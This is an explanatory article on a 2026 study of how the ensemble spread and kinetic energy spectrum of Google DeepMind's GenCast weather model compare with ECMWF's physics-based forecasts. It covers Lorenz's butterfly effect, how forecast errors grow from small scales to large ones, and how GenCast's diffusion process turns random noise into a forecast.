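# GenCast and the butterfly effect: what the GIST study of Google DeepMind's weather model found

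## The study and the forecasting systems it compares

GenCast is a weather model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that forecasts global weather up to 15 days ahead. It can produce many slightly different forecasts for the same period, so users can judge how uncertain the outlook is. Meteorologists call such a set an ensemble and each forecast in it a member. In *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency* (March 2026), Kim, Ryu and colleagues examined whether GenCast's members drift apart as expected from atmospheric physics.

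GenCast does well at synoptic scales, roughly 1,000 to 4,000 km, the size of the highs and lows on a weather map. The spread between its ensemble members grows much as it should at these scales, but it grows too weakly at planetary scales, around 10,000 km and more. GenCast has a different problem at the mesoscale (below about 400 km in the study). There the energy of the wind levels out instead of continuing to fall at finer scales, and its variance resembles white noise, meaning random values with no relation between one point and the next. This levelling is present from the first forecast step, at 12 hours, so it cannot be an error that builds up slowly over a long forecast.

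The result is narrower than "GenCast misses the butterfly effect", although the paper's title rather invites that summary. In the strict sense, the butterfly effect is the very fast growth of tiny errors at small scales, which spread to larger scales and limit prediction to about two weeks. Testing for it requires forecasts that start from almost identical states and have nothing else to push them apart. GenCast's members start from the same state, but the random numbers that the model takes in at every step separate them by far more than such tiny errors would. In June 2026 Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran the stricter test on GenCast and five other AI models. They remark that the GIST team studied the growth of uncertainty in operational forecasts, not the butterfly effect as they understand it. In their abstract, Kim and colleagues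 conclude that current ways of injecting noise produce artefacts that mimic variance "without reproducing realistic error growth physics".

The paper appeared in volume 9 of *npj Climate and Atmospheric Science*. Hisu Kim is the lead author of the six, and Jin-Ho Yoon, a professor at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology (GIST) in South Korea, is the corresponding author. On 7 May 2026, Hisu Kim and two others followed it with an account for general readers, *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, on a website that the publisher Springer Nature runs for researchers. They call GenCast's performance on the usual forecast scores "a genuine advance", often better than that of traditional models, but they criticise how the ensemble gets its variety.

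To judge the variety in GenCast's forecasts, the researchers used forecasts from throughout 2021 to compare it with two products of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation whose forecasts are the usual benchmark in the field. The two products, a single detailed forecast (IFS-HRES) and an ensemble (IFS-ENS), both come from a physics-based model.

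### Physics-based forecasts, ensembles and ERA5

A physics-based forecast begins with an analysis, the best available estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment. Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites cover the globe unevenly and their readings contain errors, so forecasters blend the readings with a short forecast from a few hours earlier, a procedure called data assimilation. A computer then divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of air motion for one small time step after another. The German model ICON, which Selz and Craig used as their reference, advances 144 seconds per step on an 80 km grid and 4.5 seconds per step on a 2.5 km grid. A 15-day forecast on the 80 km grid therefore takes 9,000 steps. Some processes, such as the churning inside a thundercloud, are too small for the grid, and others, such as radiation, lie outside the equations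 of motion. The model estimates their effect on the air in each grid cell with simplified, partly empirical formulas called parameterisations.

One run of such a model does not show how far to trust it. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a slight change in the starting state can lead to a very different outcome, and nobody knows the starting state exactly. Forecasting centres therefore run the model many times with slight variations and look at the range of results. The runs are the members of an ensemble, and the closer together they stay, the more predictable the situation is likely to be. ECMWF issued its first operational forecasts in 1979 without any estimate of uncertainty and, according to its *Fact sheet* on the subject, needed more than a decade to produce its first ensemble forecasts in 1992. If a reliable ensemble gives a 70% chance that the temperature will pass some threshold, the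 temperature should pass it in 70% of such cases. A model can get the spread wrong even where its average forecast is good.

ERA5 is ECMWF's reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. A reanalysis uses observations from earlier decades to compute an analysis for each historical date, which gives a global record with no gaps over the oceans or the poles. Most AI weather models have been trained on ERA5, and Google DeepMind trained GenCast on the 40 years from 1979 to 2018. AI forecasts are also commonly started from ERA5 and scored against it. However, ERA5 is partly the product of a model and can hold no finer detail than that model does, so an AI model trained only on ERA5 has no data from which to learn what the wind does at the smallest scales.

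### The three systems

In 2021, IFS-HRES was the single high-resolution (HRES) forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). It started from the unperturbed analysis and used a grid of about 9 km. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* lists the name HRES as obsolete from May 2026, when the same forecast became the "Ensemble Control Forecast". Because it is a single forecast, it has no spread. It can show how much energy a detailed physics-based model puts into each scale of motion, but comparisons of how members drift apart require the ensemble.

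IFS-ENS, ECMWF's ensemble, has 50 perturbed members. At the time of the study, it ran the same model as IFS-HRES on a coarser grid, 18 km against 9 km, according to Lavers's talk on ECMWF's forecasts in *The Weather Room*. The members now run at 9 km too. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) describes how the members come to differ. ECMWF adds random errors of realistic size to the observations and repeats the data assimilation, which yields 50 slightly different analyses. It then adds singular vectors to these analyses, which are the patterns of small disturbance that would grow fastest over the next 48 hours. The repeated assimilations sample errors that have already grown, while the singular vectors sample the structures likely to dominate the error from about the second day on. ECMWF also perturbs the model's physics at random to allow for errors in the parameterisations. In the scheme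 used since November 2024, the random fields vary over distances of 1,000 and 3,000 km and periods of 3 and 30 days, so, unlike white noise, they perturb neighbouring points similarly.

GenCast works without the equations. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues introduced it in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (*Nature*, 2024). It is a diffusion model, a type of generative AI that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a realistic sample remains. Each pass advances the forecast by 12 hours, so a 15-day forecast takes 30 passes, compared with 9,000 time steps for the coarse version of ICON. The grid spacing is 0.25 degrees, about 28 km at the equator. One forecast takes about 8 minutes on a single specialised Google chip, and the ensemble members can run in parallel. They can all start from the same analysis because different random numbers make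 them differ. On forecasts for 2019, Price and colleagues found GenCast more accurate than IFS-ENS in 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks). Many of those combinations are correlated, such as temperatures at neighbouring heights, but the margin is still wide.

According to *WeatherNext 3* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, Google followed GenCast with WeatherNext 2, which generates forecasts by a different method, and announced WeatherNext 3 on 3 September 2026. Researchers would need to test these newer models to know whether the GIST result applies to them.

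GenCast and IFS-ENS generate differences among their forecasts in different ways. IFS-ENS introduces small differences in the starting conditions and in the physics, and the equations of motion then shape them hour by hour. GenCast adds fresh noise at every 12-hour step and can learn only from training how to turn that noise into differences that a real atmosphere might show. How well it does this can vary with the size of the weather feature, so Kim and colleagues sorted the wind by scale.

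### Scale, wavelength and wavenumber

Any pattern of wind around the globe is a sum of waves of different lengths, much as a musical chord is a sum of notes. On a sphere the waves take the form of spherical harmonics, which do for the surface of a globe what sine waves do for a string. Meteorologists number them by how many fit around the Earth, and this number is the wavenumber, *n*. As the Earth's circumference is about 40,000 km, the wavelength follows from a simple division:

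wavelength ≈ 40,000 km / *n*

A high wavenumber therefore means a small scale. One wavelength covers a crest and a trough, so a single feature takes up about half of it. At *n* = 10, a high and the neighbouring low together span 4,000 km, and each is about 2,000 km across.

| Wavenumber *n* | Wavelength | Place in the range of scales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 40,000 km | a single wave around the whole globe; planetary |
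| 10 | about 4,000 km | the upper end of the synoptic range |
| 100 | about 400 km | the upper end of the mesoscale, as the GIST authors use the word |
| 720 | about 56 km | the finest wave that a 0.25-degree grid can hold |

The last row follows from the grid. A wave needs at least two grid points, one for the crest and one for the trough, so a 0.25-degree grid, with 1,440 points around the equator, can hold at most 720 waves. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested GenCast after the GIST study and put all its forecasts on a coarser one-degree grid. That grid has 360 points around the globe, so the analysis stops at *n* = 179, or about 220 km. It covers the upper part of the mesoscale but leaves out the finest waves that GenCast produces.

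Selz and Craig also point out that a forecast may be smooth over many adjacent grid points, so that its smallest features are much larger than the grid spacing. AI models are prone to this. In most of those they tested, the energy of the wind began to depart from that of ECMWF's model at scales somewhere between 1,000 and 500 km, whereas GenCast maintained its energy down to about 300 km. By that measure, GenCast is the sharpest AI model in their comparison, but whether its small-scale energy corresponds to real weather is an open question.

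The rest of the argument relies mainly on two quantities, the kinetic energy (KE) spectrum and difference kinetic energy (DKE). The KE spectrum is the energy of the wind sorted by wavenumber, and it can be computed for a single forecast. DKE measures how much the members of an ensemble disagree. It is the variance of the west-to-east wind between members plus the variance of the south-to-north wind. When DKE is also sorted by wavenumber, it gives the size of the uncertainty at each scale. The planetary part of the GIST finding concerns how the ensemble's spread grows, which DKE measures, while the flat stretch at the mesoscale is a feature of the KE spectrum.

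### The 300 hPa level

Kim and colleagues measured the wind at 300 hectopascals (hPa). Meteorologists often give height as air pressure, which falls from about 1,013 hPa at sea level to 300 hPa at roughly 9 km, near the cruising altitude of airliners. The jet streams, narrow bands of fast wind that circle the globe from west to east, blow near this level. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* says the team chose this level because small errors there quickly amplify into major shifts in the weather. Selz and Craig also used 300 hPa, but Chen and colleagues used 500 hPa, in the middle of the layer where weather occurs, so the three studies' results do not all apply to the same height. None of the studies measured rain or wind at the ground, and a flaw at jet-stream height may not appear in those at the same strength.

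The choice of quantity also matters when comparing the GIST finding with the original GenCast paper, because a model can reproduce the fine structure of humidity at a lower level and still get the wind near the jet stream wrong. Price and colleagues reported that GenCast's forecasts are sharp and that their spectra closely match those of ERA5 both one day and 15 days ahead. The example in their main text, from the approach of Typhoon Hagibis to Japan in October 2019, is a spectrum of humidity at 700 hPa, about 3 km up, so a close match there could coexist with the mesoscale noise in the GIST finding.

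## How small errors grow in the atmosphere

GenCast's ensemble members should drift apart the way errors grow in the real atmosphere, which depends on how large the errors are at the start. The errors in today's forecasts grow mainly at the scale of high- and low-pressure systems. Tiny errors grow much faster. People often call both kinds of growth the butterfly effect, but only the growth of tiny errors sets a limit on prediction that better observations cannot extend.

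### Two ideas with one name

The popular idea of the butterfly effect goes back to Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT. *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) describes a much simplified model of convection with three equations. Two slightly different starting states can evolve into considerably different ones, even though the equations contain no randomness.

Errors in such a system grow exponentially on average, doubling in a fixed time until they are about as large as the system's own variations. According to Palmer's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024), Lorenz said in a 1972 talk that errors in the position and strength of low-pressure systems double in about three days. If all errors behaved like that, halving the initial error would add only three days of useful forecast, and cutting it to a thousandth (about ten halvings) would add thirty. Further halvings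 would keep adding three days each, so sensitivity to the starting state does not imply a fixed horizon. Lorenz (1982) noted that the atmosphere's instability is not enough by itself to show how far ahead forecasts must become very uncertain.

In 1969 Lorenz proposed that in flows with many scales of motion, two almost identical states would come to differ as much as two states picked at random, and that reducing the initial error could not delay this beyond a finite limit. *Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) restates this by dividing systems into two classes. In one, a small enough initial error keeps the error at any later date as small as anyone likes. In the other, the later error cannot be reduced below some minimum unless the initial error is exactly zero. Lorenz placed the atmosphere in the second class and estimated its limit at slightly over two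 weeks. Charney and colleagues had reached a similar figure in 1966 from the five-day doubling time of errors in an early global model. Some researchers still dispute the figure.

The butterfly comes from the title of Lorenz's 1972 talk, which asked whether a butterfly flapping its wings in Brazil could cause a tornado in Texas. The talk informally described his 1969 result, so Palmer calls that result the "real butterfly effect". Selz and Craig use the term in the same strict sense.

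### Adding up the turnover times

Lorenz's 1969 argument depends on how quickly eddies of different sizes change. An eddy's turnover time is its size divided by its typical wind speed, which is roughly how long air takes to cross it. Smaller eddies have weaker winds, but they turn over faster because size shrinks more than wind speed does. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) sets out the standard scaling for turbulent flow, in which wind speed is proportional to the cube root of eddy size. An eddy one-eighth as wide therefore has half the wind speed and turns over in a quarter of the time.

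Suppose now that an error has swamped all eddies of one size, and that it needs about one turnover time to swamp the eddies twice as large. The time before a minute error spoils the forecast of a large weather system is then the sum of the turnover times at all the scales in between. Whether that sum has a limit depends on the kinetic energy spectrum, which here is written E(*n*) for wavenumber *n*. Leung and colleagues point out that only one combination of *n* and E(*n*) has the units of time:

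turnover time ∝ 1 / √(*n*³ E(*n*))

If the energy falls as *n* to the power −*p*, the turnover time varies as *n* to the power (*p* − 3)/2. For *p* = 5/3, the exponent of the turnover time is −2/3, so each halving of the scale multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. For *p* = 3, the exponent is zero, and eddies of every size take the same time to turn over.

Calculating the turnover time in hours requires one measured value. In *Atmospheric Predictability*, Durran and Gingrich (2014) took an energy density of about 200,000 m³/s² at a wavelength of 400 km from aircraft data. With the wavenumber defined as 2π divided by the wavelength, the formula gives a turnover time of about 36,000 seconds, or 10 hours. The table starts from this value for both slopes and traces the error back from 400 km to smaller and smaller scales.

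| Error spreads from → to | Time, slope −5/3 | Running total | Time, slope −3 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 → 400 km | 10.0 h | 10.0 h | 10 h | 10 h |
| 100 → 200 km | 6.3 h | 16.3 h | 10 h | 20 h |
| 50 → 100 km | 4.0 h | 20.3 h | 10 h | 30 h |
| 25 → 50 km | 2.5 h | 22.8 h | 10 h | 40 h |
| 12.5 → 25 km | 1.6 h | 24.3 h | 10 h | 50 h |
| all smaller scales | 2.7 h | 27.0 h | no limit | no limit |

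The two sums, written out, are:

slope −5/3: 10 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) = 10 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 27 hours

slope −3: 10 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + …), which grows for ever

With the shallower slope, a forecaster who knew the wind perfectly down to 12.5 km would have about 24 hours before errors from smaller scales spoiled the forecast at the 400 km scale. Knowing the wind perfectly at all smaller scales too would add less than three hours. With the steeper slope, each halving of the smallest observed scale would add another ten hours, so observing ever smaller scales could extend the forecast indefinitely.

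Palmer gives a simpler example with rounder numbers. In it, a weather model is good for seven days, and each halving of its grid spacing resolves smaller scales, where errors grow twice as fast. The first halving therefore adds three and a half days rather than another seven. The next adds half as much, and with further halvings the total approaches 14 days but never exceeds it.

The absolute times are less reliable than the ratios between them, because dimensional reasoning does not determine the constant factor. For example, measuring an eddy by its full wavelength, without dividing by 2π, would make every time in the table about six times as long.

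### The slopes in the real atmosphere

Nastrom and Gage published the decisive measurements in 1985, using wind and temperature readings from commercial aircraft. Durran and Gingrich note that most of the readings came from heights between 9 and 14 km, so they apply to roughly the same part of the atmosphere as the 300 hPa winds in the GIST study. The energy of the wind falls roughly as *n* to the power −3 at wavelengths well above 400 km, and roughly as *n* to the power −5/3 at shorter wavelengths. The slope changes gradually, with the transition centred on about 400 km. A tenfold reduction in scale cuts the energy density by a factor of 1,000 in the synoptic range but only by about 46 in the mesoscale. The real spectrum becomes shallower near the scale where GenCast's levels out, but it keeps falling.

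The small scales of the atmosphere therefore have the slope for which the sum converges. The total stays finite despite the steeper range above 400 km, because the Earth has room for only a few more doublings. Five doublings lead from 400 km to 12,800 km, well into the planetary scales. At ten hours each, they add 50 hours to the earlier 27, for a total of a little over three days. If eddies take six times longer to turn over, the total is about 20 days. This range is far too wide to confirm a limit of two weeks. The argument gives a reason to expect a limit, but fuller models are needed to estimate its value.

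Lorenz's model used an equation for two-dimensional flow, which produces a spectrum with a slope of −3 when energy enters at large scales, yet Lorenz assumed a slope of −5/3. In *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (2008), Rotunno and Snyder adapted the model to equations that do produce the −5/3 slope. According to Durran and Gingrich, they found that the slope of the spectrum largely determines how the error evolves, and that the choice of equations matters much less.

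The case of a slope of exactly −3 is not settled. Lorenz extrapolated a turnover exponent of zero there from values of 2/3 at a slope of −5/3 and 1/3 at −7/3. Leung and colleagues got an exponent of 0.05 when they ran Lorenz's model at −3, and 0.24 in five pairs of direct simulations of two-dimensional flow. Any positive exponent makes the sum finite, but at 0.05 the sum is about 29 times its largest term, compared with 2.7 times for the −5/3 slope. Leung and colleagues could not explain why their results differ from Lorenz's and left the problem open.

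One objection to a finite limit on forecasting comes from a mathematical proof that, in two-dimensional flow with viscosity, a small enough initial error permits a forecast of any length. Leung and colleagues accept the proof but show that it doesn't help forecasters while the smallest scales in their models are much larger than those at which viscosity smooths out the eddies. In weather models, the smallest scales are too large by at least seven or eight orders of magnitude. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the finite limit is a rigorous property of the equations for three-dimensional flow.

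Simulations of three-dimensional turbulence support the main premise that finer detail makes errors grow faster. In *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations*, Budanur and Kantz (2022) simulated the same flow on coarser and finer grids and measured how quickly tiny errors grew. Each halving of the grid spacing raised the growth rate by about 25%. That is a smaller increase than the turnover formula implies, but it still limits the benefit of a finer observing network if the initial error shrinks only in proportion to the grid spacing. Below a certain spacing, errors grow so much faster that the forecast horizon shortens despite the smaller initial error.

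In a doctoral thesis, Leung used simplified turbulence models whose energy spectrum, like the atmosphere's, is steep at synoptic scales and shallower in the mesoscale. The steep range strongly damped the fast growth of small errors in the upper mesoscale, from roughly 400 down to 40 km, so this growth may emerge only in models that resolve a few kilometres. The shortest wave that GenCast's grid can represent is about 56 km long, within the damped range, so even a model with flawless physics might show only muted fast growth on that grid. It should probably still show some, since Palmer notes that the coarse physics-based model in an earlier experiment by Selz and Craig produced rapid growth of small errors, though less dramatically than the fine-resolution model.

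### From a single cloud to the whole planet

The turnover argument treats the atmosphere as a set of eddies and leaves out clouds, where the fastest growth of real forecast errors begins. In 2007, Zhang and colleagues proposed a more physical account in which errors grow in three stages. Selz and Craig judge the models they test against this account.

Small errors first grow in convection, the rising of warm, moist air that produces showers and thunderstorms. As the air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases latent heat, which makes the air rise faster. A minute difference in temperature or moisture can determine whether a cloud grows tall or dissipates, and the heating then amplifies that difference. Within 6 to 12 hours, the cloud fields of two forecasts that start almost identical are completely decorrelated, so a storm's position in one can't be used to predict its position in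 the other.

These differences spread beyond the storms themselves. A storm heats the air around it and pushes air outwards near its top, so moving the storm also moves the heating and outflow. The resulting disturbance travels away in the divergent part of the wind, the part that flows together or apart, and in gravity waves, which are ripples that arise when buoyancy pulls displaced air back towards its level. In a second stage, called geostrophic adjustment, the Earth's rotation turns some of the disturbance into a lasting swirl as the flow settles towards a balance between the pressure force and the deflecting force of the rotation. An error in the position of a cloud thus becomes a slight error in the large rotating currents that steer the weather.

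From there the balanced errors grow at synoptic scales, mainly through baroclinic instability, the process by which lows draw energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles. A low ends up too deep or too far east, the error spreads to the neighbouring highs and lows, and after about two weeks even the planetary waves of the two forecasts no longer resemble each other.

In *Intrinsic versus Practical Limits of Atmospheric Predictability* (2016), Sun and Zhang simulated idealised storm systems with and without moist convection to test how much clouds affect error growth. In the dry version, baroclinic instability controlled the growth, and every reduction in the initial error improved the forecast, without limit. This resembles the popular butterfly effect of 1963. With strong moist convection, errors grew rapidly from small scales to large ones, as the strict version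 of the butterfly effect requires.

### Why operational forecasts begin with the slow stage

Today's forecasts skip the first two stages because their small-scale errors can hardly grow any further. Palmer attributes this to the spacing of observations. They are typically a few tens of kilometres apart, so they determine the large weather patterns accurately but leave structures of a few kilometres almost unknown. Errors at that small scale are nearly saturated, meaning that the forecast is about as wrong there as a randomly chosen state of the atmosphere would be. The large-scale errors are small by comparison, so they can still grow a lot, and they start growing at once.

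Data from ECMWF's ensemble, IFS-ENS, fit this account. Chen and colleagues found that its spread at *n* = 100, or about 400 km, was saturated from the start and stayed level throughout the forecast, while the spread at larger scales grew. So a flat DKE line at the mesoscale is normal in an operational ensemble and is not in itself a fault.

Durran and Gingrich go further, arguing that small-scale initial errors hardly matter in practice. They examined 100-member forecasts of two winter storms on the US East Coast from a regional model on a 5 km grid. The initial differences between members had most of their energy at the largest scales and grew markedly there within the first six hours, without errors first having to spread up from smaller scales. They then used a simple turbulence model and found that removing all initial error at wavelengths below 400 km made virtually no difference from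 hour six onwards. When they removed the error above 400 km instead, errors at about 100 km took roughly three times as long to reach the same size.

Errors also spread from large scales to small ones, and with a −5/3 slope they do so very quickly. A slight error in a large system soon disrupts the small eddies inside it, and the errors in those eddies then spread back up as they would if they had started there. Lorenz had already found this in 1969, in a less famous companion experiment where he placed the initial error at the largest scale and predictability was lost just as fast. Durran and Gingrich estimate that an error of 0.2% in the energy at 400 km does as much damage as a total error at 10 km. They also warn that the early loss of small features in a forecast does not show where the error came from, because relative errors become noticeable at the smallest scales first, even when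 all the initial error was large-scale.

Their turbulence model contains neither convective clouds nor baroclinic instability, so it cannot show how much the cloud route contributes. Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, included both. They ran five-member ensembles with a 40 km version of ICON for 12 starting dates between October 2016 and September 2017. That grid is too coarse for individual thunderstorms, so they used a convection scheme with a random component to represent the errors that storms would cause. They ran the forecasts with initial uncertainty set to 100%, 50%, 20%, 10% and 0.1% of ECMWF's estimate. They measured predictability by the time it took DKE at 300 hPa, also used in the GIST study, to reach half of its climatological value.

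The way errors grew changed when the initial errors were about 10% of their present amplitude. Above that level, errors grew mainly through large-scale motions in which moisture plays little part, and reducing the initial errors made longer forecasts possible. Below it, the main process was fast error growth in clouds, which then spread to larger scales, and reducing the initial errors further extended forecasts very little. Because DKE is proportional to the square of the wind differences, the members would have to start with about a hundredth of their present DKE before the strict butterfly effect dominated.

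Selz and colleagues estimate that reaching that point would lengthen useful forecasts by about four to five days, not counting improvements to the models themselves. Zhang, Sun and colleagues put the practical limit for day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes at around 10 days in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (2019). Together, the two figures come to about two weeks, close to Lorenz's 1969 estimate, although Selz and colleagues got their figure from a model that represents clouds and storms.

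Selz and colleagues found that error growth through clouds is unimportant on average at present error levels. They repeated some runs with a conventional convection scheme that has no random component, which removes part of the fast error growth. This lengthened predictability by 5 to 10%, but only in runs that started from small errors.

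## How GenCast turns random noise into a forecast

The first successful AI weather models gave a single forecast that was accurate on average but too smooth. Their developers typically trained them to minimise the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. When several outcomes are possible, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of those outcomes. If a low-pressure system might pass either north or south of a city, the average is one broad, shallow low across both tracks, which the real atmosphere would not produce.

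Averaging removes small features first. Suppose a wave is equally likely to be in either of two positions 200 km apart. If the wave is 400 km long, the crests of one version fall on the troughs of the other, and the average is flat. If it is 4,000 km long, averaging removes only about 2% of its energy.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the differences in atmospheric mesoscale kinetic energy spectra*, measured how much energy is missing from Huawei's AI model, Pangu-Weather. They ran it and a physics-based model, MPAS, for 11 days, starting both from ERA5 on 10 July 2021. At 300 hPa and *n* = 100 (about 400 km), Pangu-Weather had 56% of ERA5's energy in the rotational wind, the part that swirls, and 25% in the divergent wind. At 100 hPa, around 16 km up, the figures were 13% and 15%. Although Pangu-Weather has a 0.25-degree grid, its energy was realistic only at scales above about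 1,000 km. Its forecasts of the large-scale pattern were still more accurate than those of MPAS for the first eight days. The percentages come from a single case, and Li and colleagues mention the training objective only as one possible cause.

Averaging also weakens the forecast wind. Two equally likely winds of 10 m/s from opposite directions average to no wind. In *GenCast*, the preprint of their *Nature* paper, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) found that this made GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, forecast much too low wind speeds at long lead times. Running such a model from many slightly different starting states does not solve the problem, because each forecast is still blurred. DeepMind designed GenCast to produce one possible outcome at a time instead of the average.

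### One 12-hour step

GenCast starts from two weather states, the current one and the one 12 hours earlier. Each contains six surface variables, and six more at each of 13 heights, on a grid of 720 by 1,440 points. That makes about 87 million numbers. The model computes the state 12 hours later in four stages:

1. It draws a field of random noise with the same dimensions as a weather state.
2. A neural network, the denoiser, takes in this field, the two weather states and the noise level, which is the standard deviation of the noise. It estimates what the field would be without noise.
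3. A solver moves the noisy field part of the way towards that estimate, which lowers the noise level. The model repeats the second and third stages until the noise level reaches zero, after 20 passes.
4. The model rescales the finished field and adds it to the current weather state.

The finished field is the change in the weather over 12 hours, except for precipitation, which GenCast generates directly. DeepMind scales each variable so that its 12-hour changes have a standard deviation of 1, and noise levels are in the same units.

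The denoiser first transfers the data from the grid to a mesh of about 41,000 points, spread almost evenly over the globe and roughly 120 km apart. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, then exchanges information between mesh points in 16 rounds. A final network transfers the result back to the grid. Because the mesh is coarser than the grid, each mesh point has to store the finer detail around it in a list of 512 numbers.

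DeepMind trains the denoiser to minimise squared error too, so each of its estimates is also an average. GenCast avoids a blurred forecast because it never jumps straight to the first estimate. Suppose, as a simple example with one number, that the change at some place will be either +1 or −1, with equal probability. A model trained on squared error forecasts 0. For a noisy value *x* at noise level σ, the best estimate is tanh(*x*/σ²), which lies between −1 and +1. The table shows the steps of a solver that starts at +40 and adds no further noise.

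| Noise level σ | Noisy value *x* | Denoiser's best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

The first estimate is almost exactly the blurred average. As the noise level falls, the noisy value becomes less compatible with −1, and the estimate settles on +1. A start at −40 would have ended at −1. The random start determines which outcome the process reaches, and over many random starts, each outcome appears about as often as its probability implies.

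### The noise and its levels

GenCast uses white noise on the sphere, which has the same expected power in every spherical harmonic that the grid can resolve. Independent random numbers at each grid point would have extra power at small scales, because the grid points are closer together near the poles. Price and colleagues found that correcting for this brought a small but consistent improvement.

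About 98% of this noise's variance is in the mesoscale, at wavelengths below 400 km. There are (*n* + 1)² harmonics up to wavenumber *n*, so those up to *n* = 100, with wavelengths of 400 km or more, make up only about 2% of the harmonics on a 0.25-degree grid. Real weather has most of its energy in large systems, so the noise hides small features much more thoroughly than large ones. During the 20 passes, the large systems emerge first, and the smallest features appear only near the end.

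For the noise levels and much else, Price and colleagues follow *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022), a paper on image generation by Karras and colleagues. The level at the start of pass *i* + 1 is:

σᵢ = (80^(1/7) + (*i*/19) × (0.03^(1/7) − 80^(1/7)))⁷, for *i* = 0 to 19

The noise at the start is 80 times as large as a typical 12-hour change in the weather, so the first field is almost entirely noise. The last pass reduces the noise from 0.03 times that change to zero. The solver, DPMSolver++2S, runs the denoiser twice in every pass except the last, so each 12-hour step takes 39 runs.

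GenCast also adds fresh noise along the way, a technique called stochastic churn. According to *The Uncanny Valley* (2024), a review of diffusion models, this corrects errors from earlier passes. With the settings in the preprint, each pass that starts at a noise level of 0.75 or more first raises that level by 12.5% (a churn rate of 2.5 divided by 20 passes). The model also makes the added noise 5% stronger than this increase requires:

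added noise = 1.05 × √(1.125² − 1) × σ ≈ 0.54σ

| Pass | Noise level at the start | Fresh noise added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 43 |
| 6 | 20 | 11 |
| 11 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| 14 | 1.04 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.64 | none |
| 18 | 0.12 | none |
| 20 | 0.03 | none |

Noise therefore enters at the start of each 12-hour step and again in each of the first 14 passes, while the last six passes only remove it.

### From one step to 15 days

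To continue the forecast, GenCast treats its own output as the current state, draws new noise and repeats the procedure. Thirty steps make 15 days. With X⁰ as the starting state and X⁻¹ as the state 12 hours before it, the probability of a whole forecast is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

P(X¹, …, X³⁰ | X⁰, X⁻¹) = P(X¹ | X⁰, X⁻¹) × P(X² | X¹, X⁰) × … × P(X³⁰ | X²⁹, X²⁸)

Each factor is the probability of the next state given the two before it. Price and colleagues found that two earlier states work better than one, because a single state on this grid leaves out much about the real atmosphere.

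The members differ after the first step, and each continues from its own weather with new noise. Over 15 days, one member uses 30 starting fields of noise and adds fresh noise 420 times, and the denoiser runs 1,170 times.

GenCast uses a 12-hour step because ECMWF made ERA5, the model's training data, by taking in observations in 12-hour blocks. Two states within one block share the same observations and differ less than two states from neighbouring blocks. A shorter step would have mixed changes within blocks and changes between blocks in the training data, whereas a 12-hour step always leads into the next block.

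### Training

For each training example, DeepMind takes the real 12-hour change from ERA5, adds noise at a level between 0.02 and 88, and has the denoiser estimate the original change. The squared error has three weights. The first is the area of the grid cell, which keeps the crowded polar points from counting too much. The second depends on the variable and its height. The third depends on the noise level and equals 1 + 1/σ², so an error of a given size counts about 1,100 times as much at level 0.03 as at level 80. The small errors of the last passes therefore still matter in training. No weight depends on the size of the weather feature, and no term compares the energy spectrum of a forecast with that of the real atmosphere.

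The network trained for 2 million steps on ERA5 data at one degree, then for 64,000 steps at the finer resolution of 0.25 degrees, so it learned about waves shorter than about 220 km only in the last 3% of its training steps.

### Where noise could remain

A perfect denoiser would leave no noise at the end of a step. A real one makes errors, which could let noise through at several points in the design.

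In the last pass, the denoiser's output is a weighted copy of the noisy field plus a correction from the network. The copy's weight is 1/(1 + σ²), where σ is the noise level, so at a noise level of 0.03 it is 99.9%. Almost all the remaining noise therefore stays in the output unless the network's correction cancels it. Overall, this noise has less than 0.1% of the variance of a typical 12-hour change in the weather, but nearly all of it is at small scales, where real changes are also weak.

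The 5% boost to the fresh noise is another possible source. It leaves the field with about 1% more noise than the level given to the denoiser. Denoisers trained on squared error tend to remove slightly too much, including real detail, and the boost is meant to offset this. If it is larger than necessary, some surplus noise could carry over into the later passes.

Any noise left after a step carries into the next one, because GenCast adds each predicted change to the current state. The noise persists until the network predicts a change that cancels it. DeepMind trained the network only on single steps that start from ERA5, so it never had to cancel noise from an earlier step during training. By contrast, DeepMind trained GraphCast partly on sequences of 12 of its own forecasts, so errors in its output affected later steps during training.

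### How this differs from IFS-ENS

IFS-ENS varies the starting states and the model's physics, whereas all the spread in the *Nature* version of GenCast comes from the noise. In principle, the noise can represent uncertainty in both the starting state and the model. ERA5 states contain errors and omit small-scale detail, so similar states in the training data lead to a range of later states, and GenCast learns that range.

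GenCast also doesn't compute any states between hour 0 and hour 12, so differences between its members appear in a single step, whereas those in IFS-ENS grow gradually.

In the preprint, Price and colleagues also varied GenCast's starting states, using differences between the members of ERA5's small ensemble. Forecast scores hardly changed. Without these variations, GenCast's forecasts stayed somewhat too close together from about the second or third day on, but most of the spread remained.

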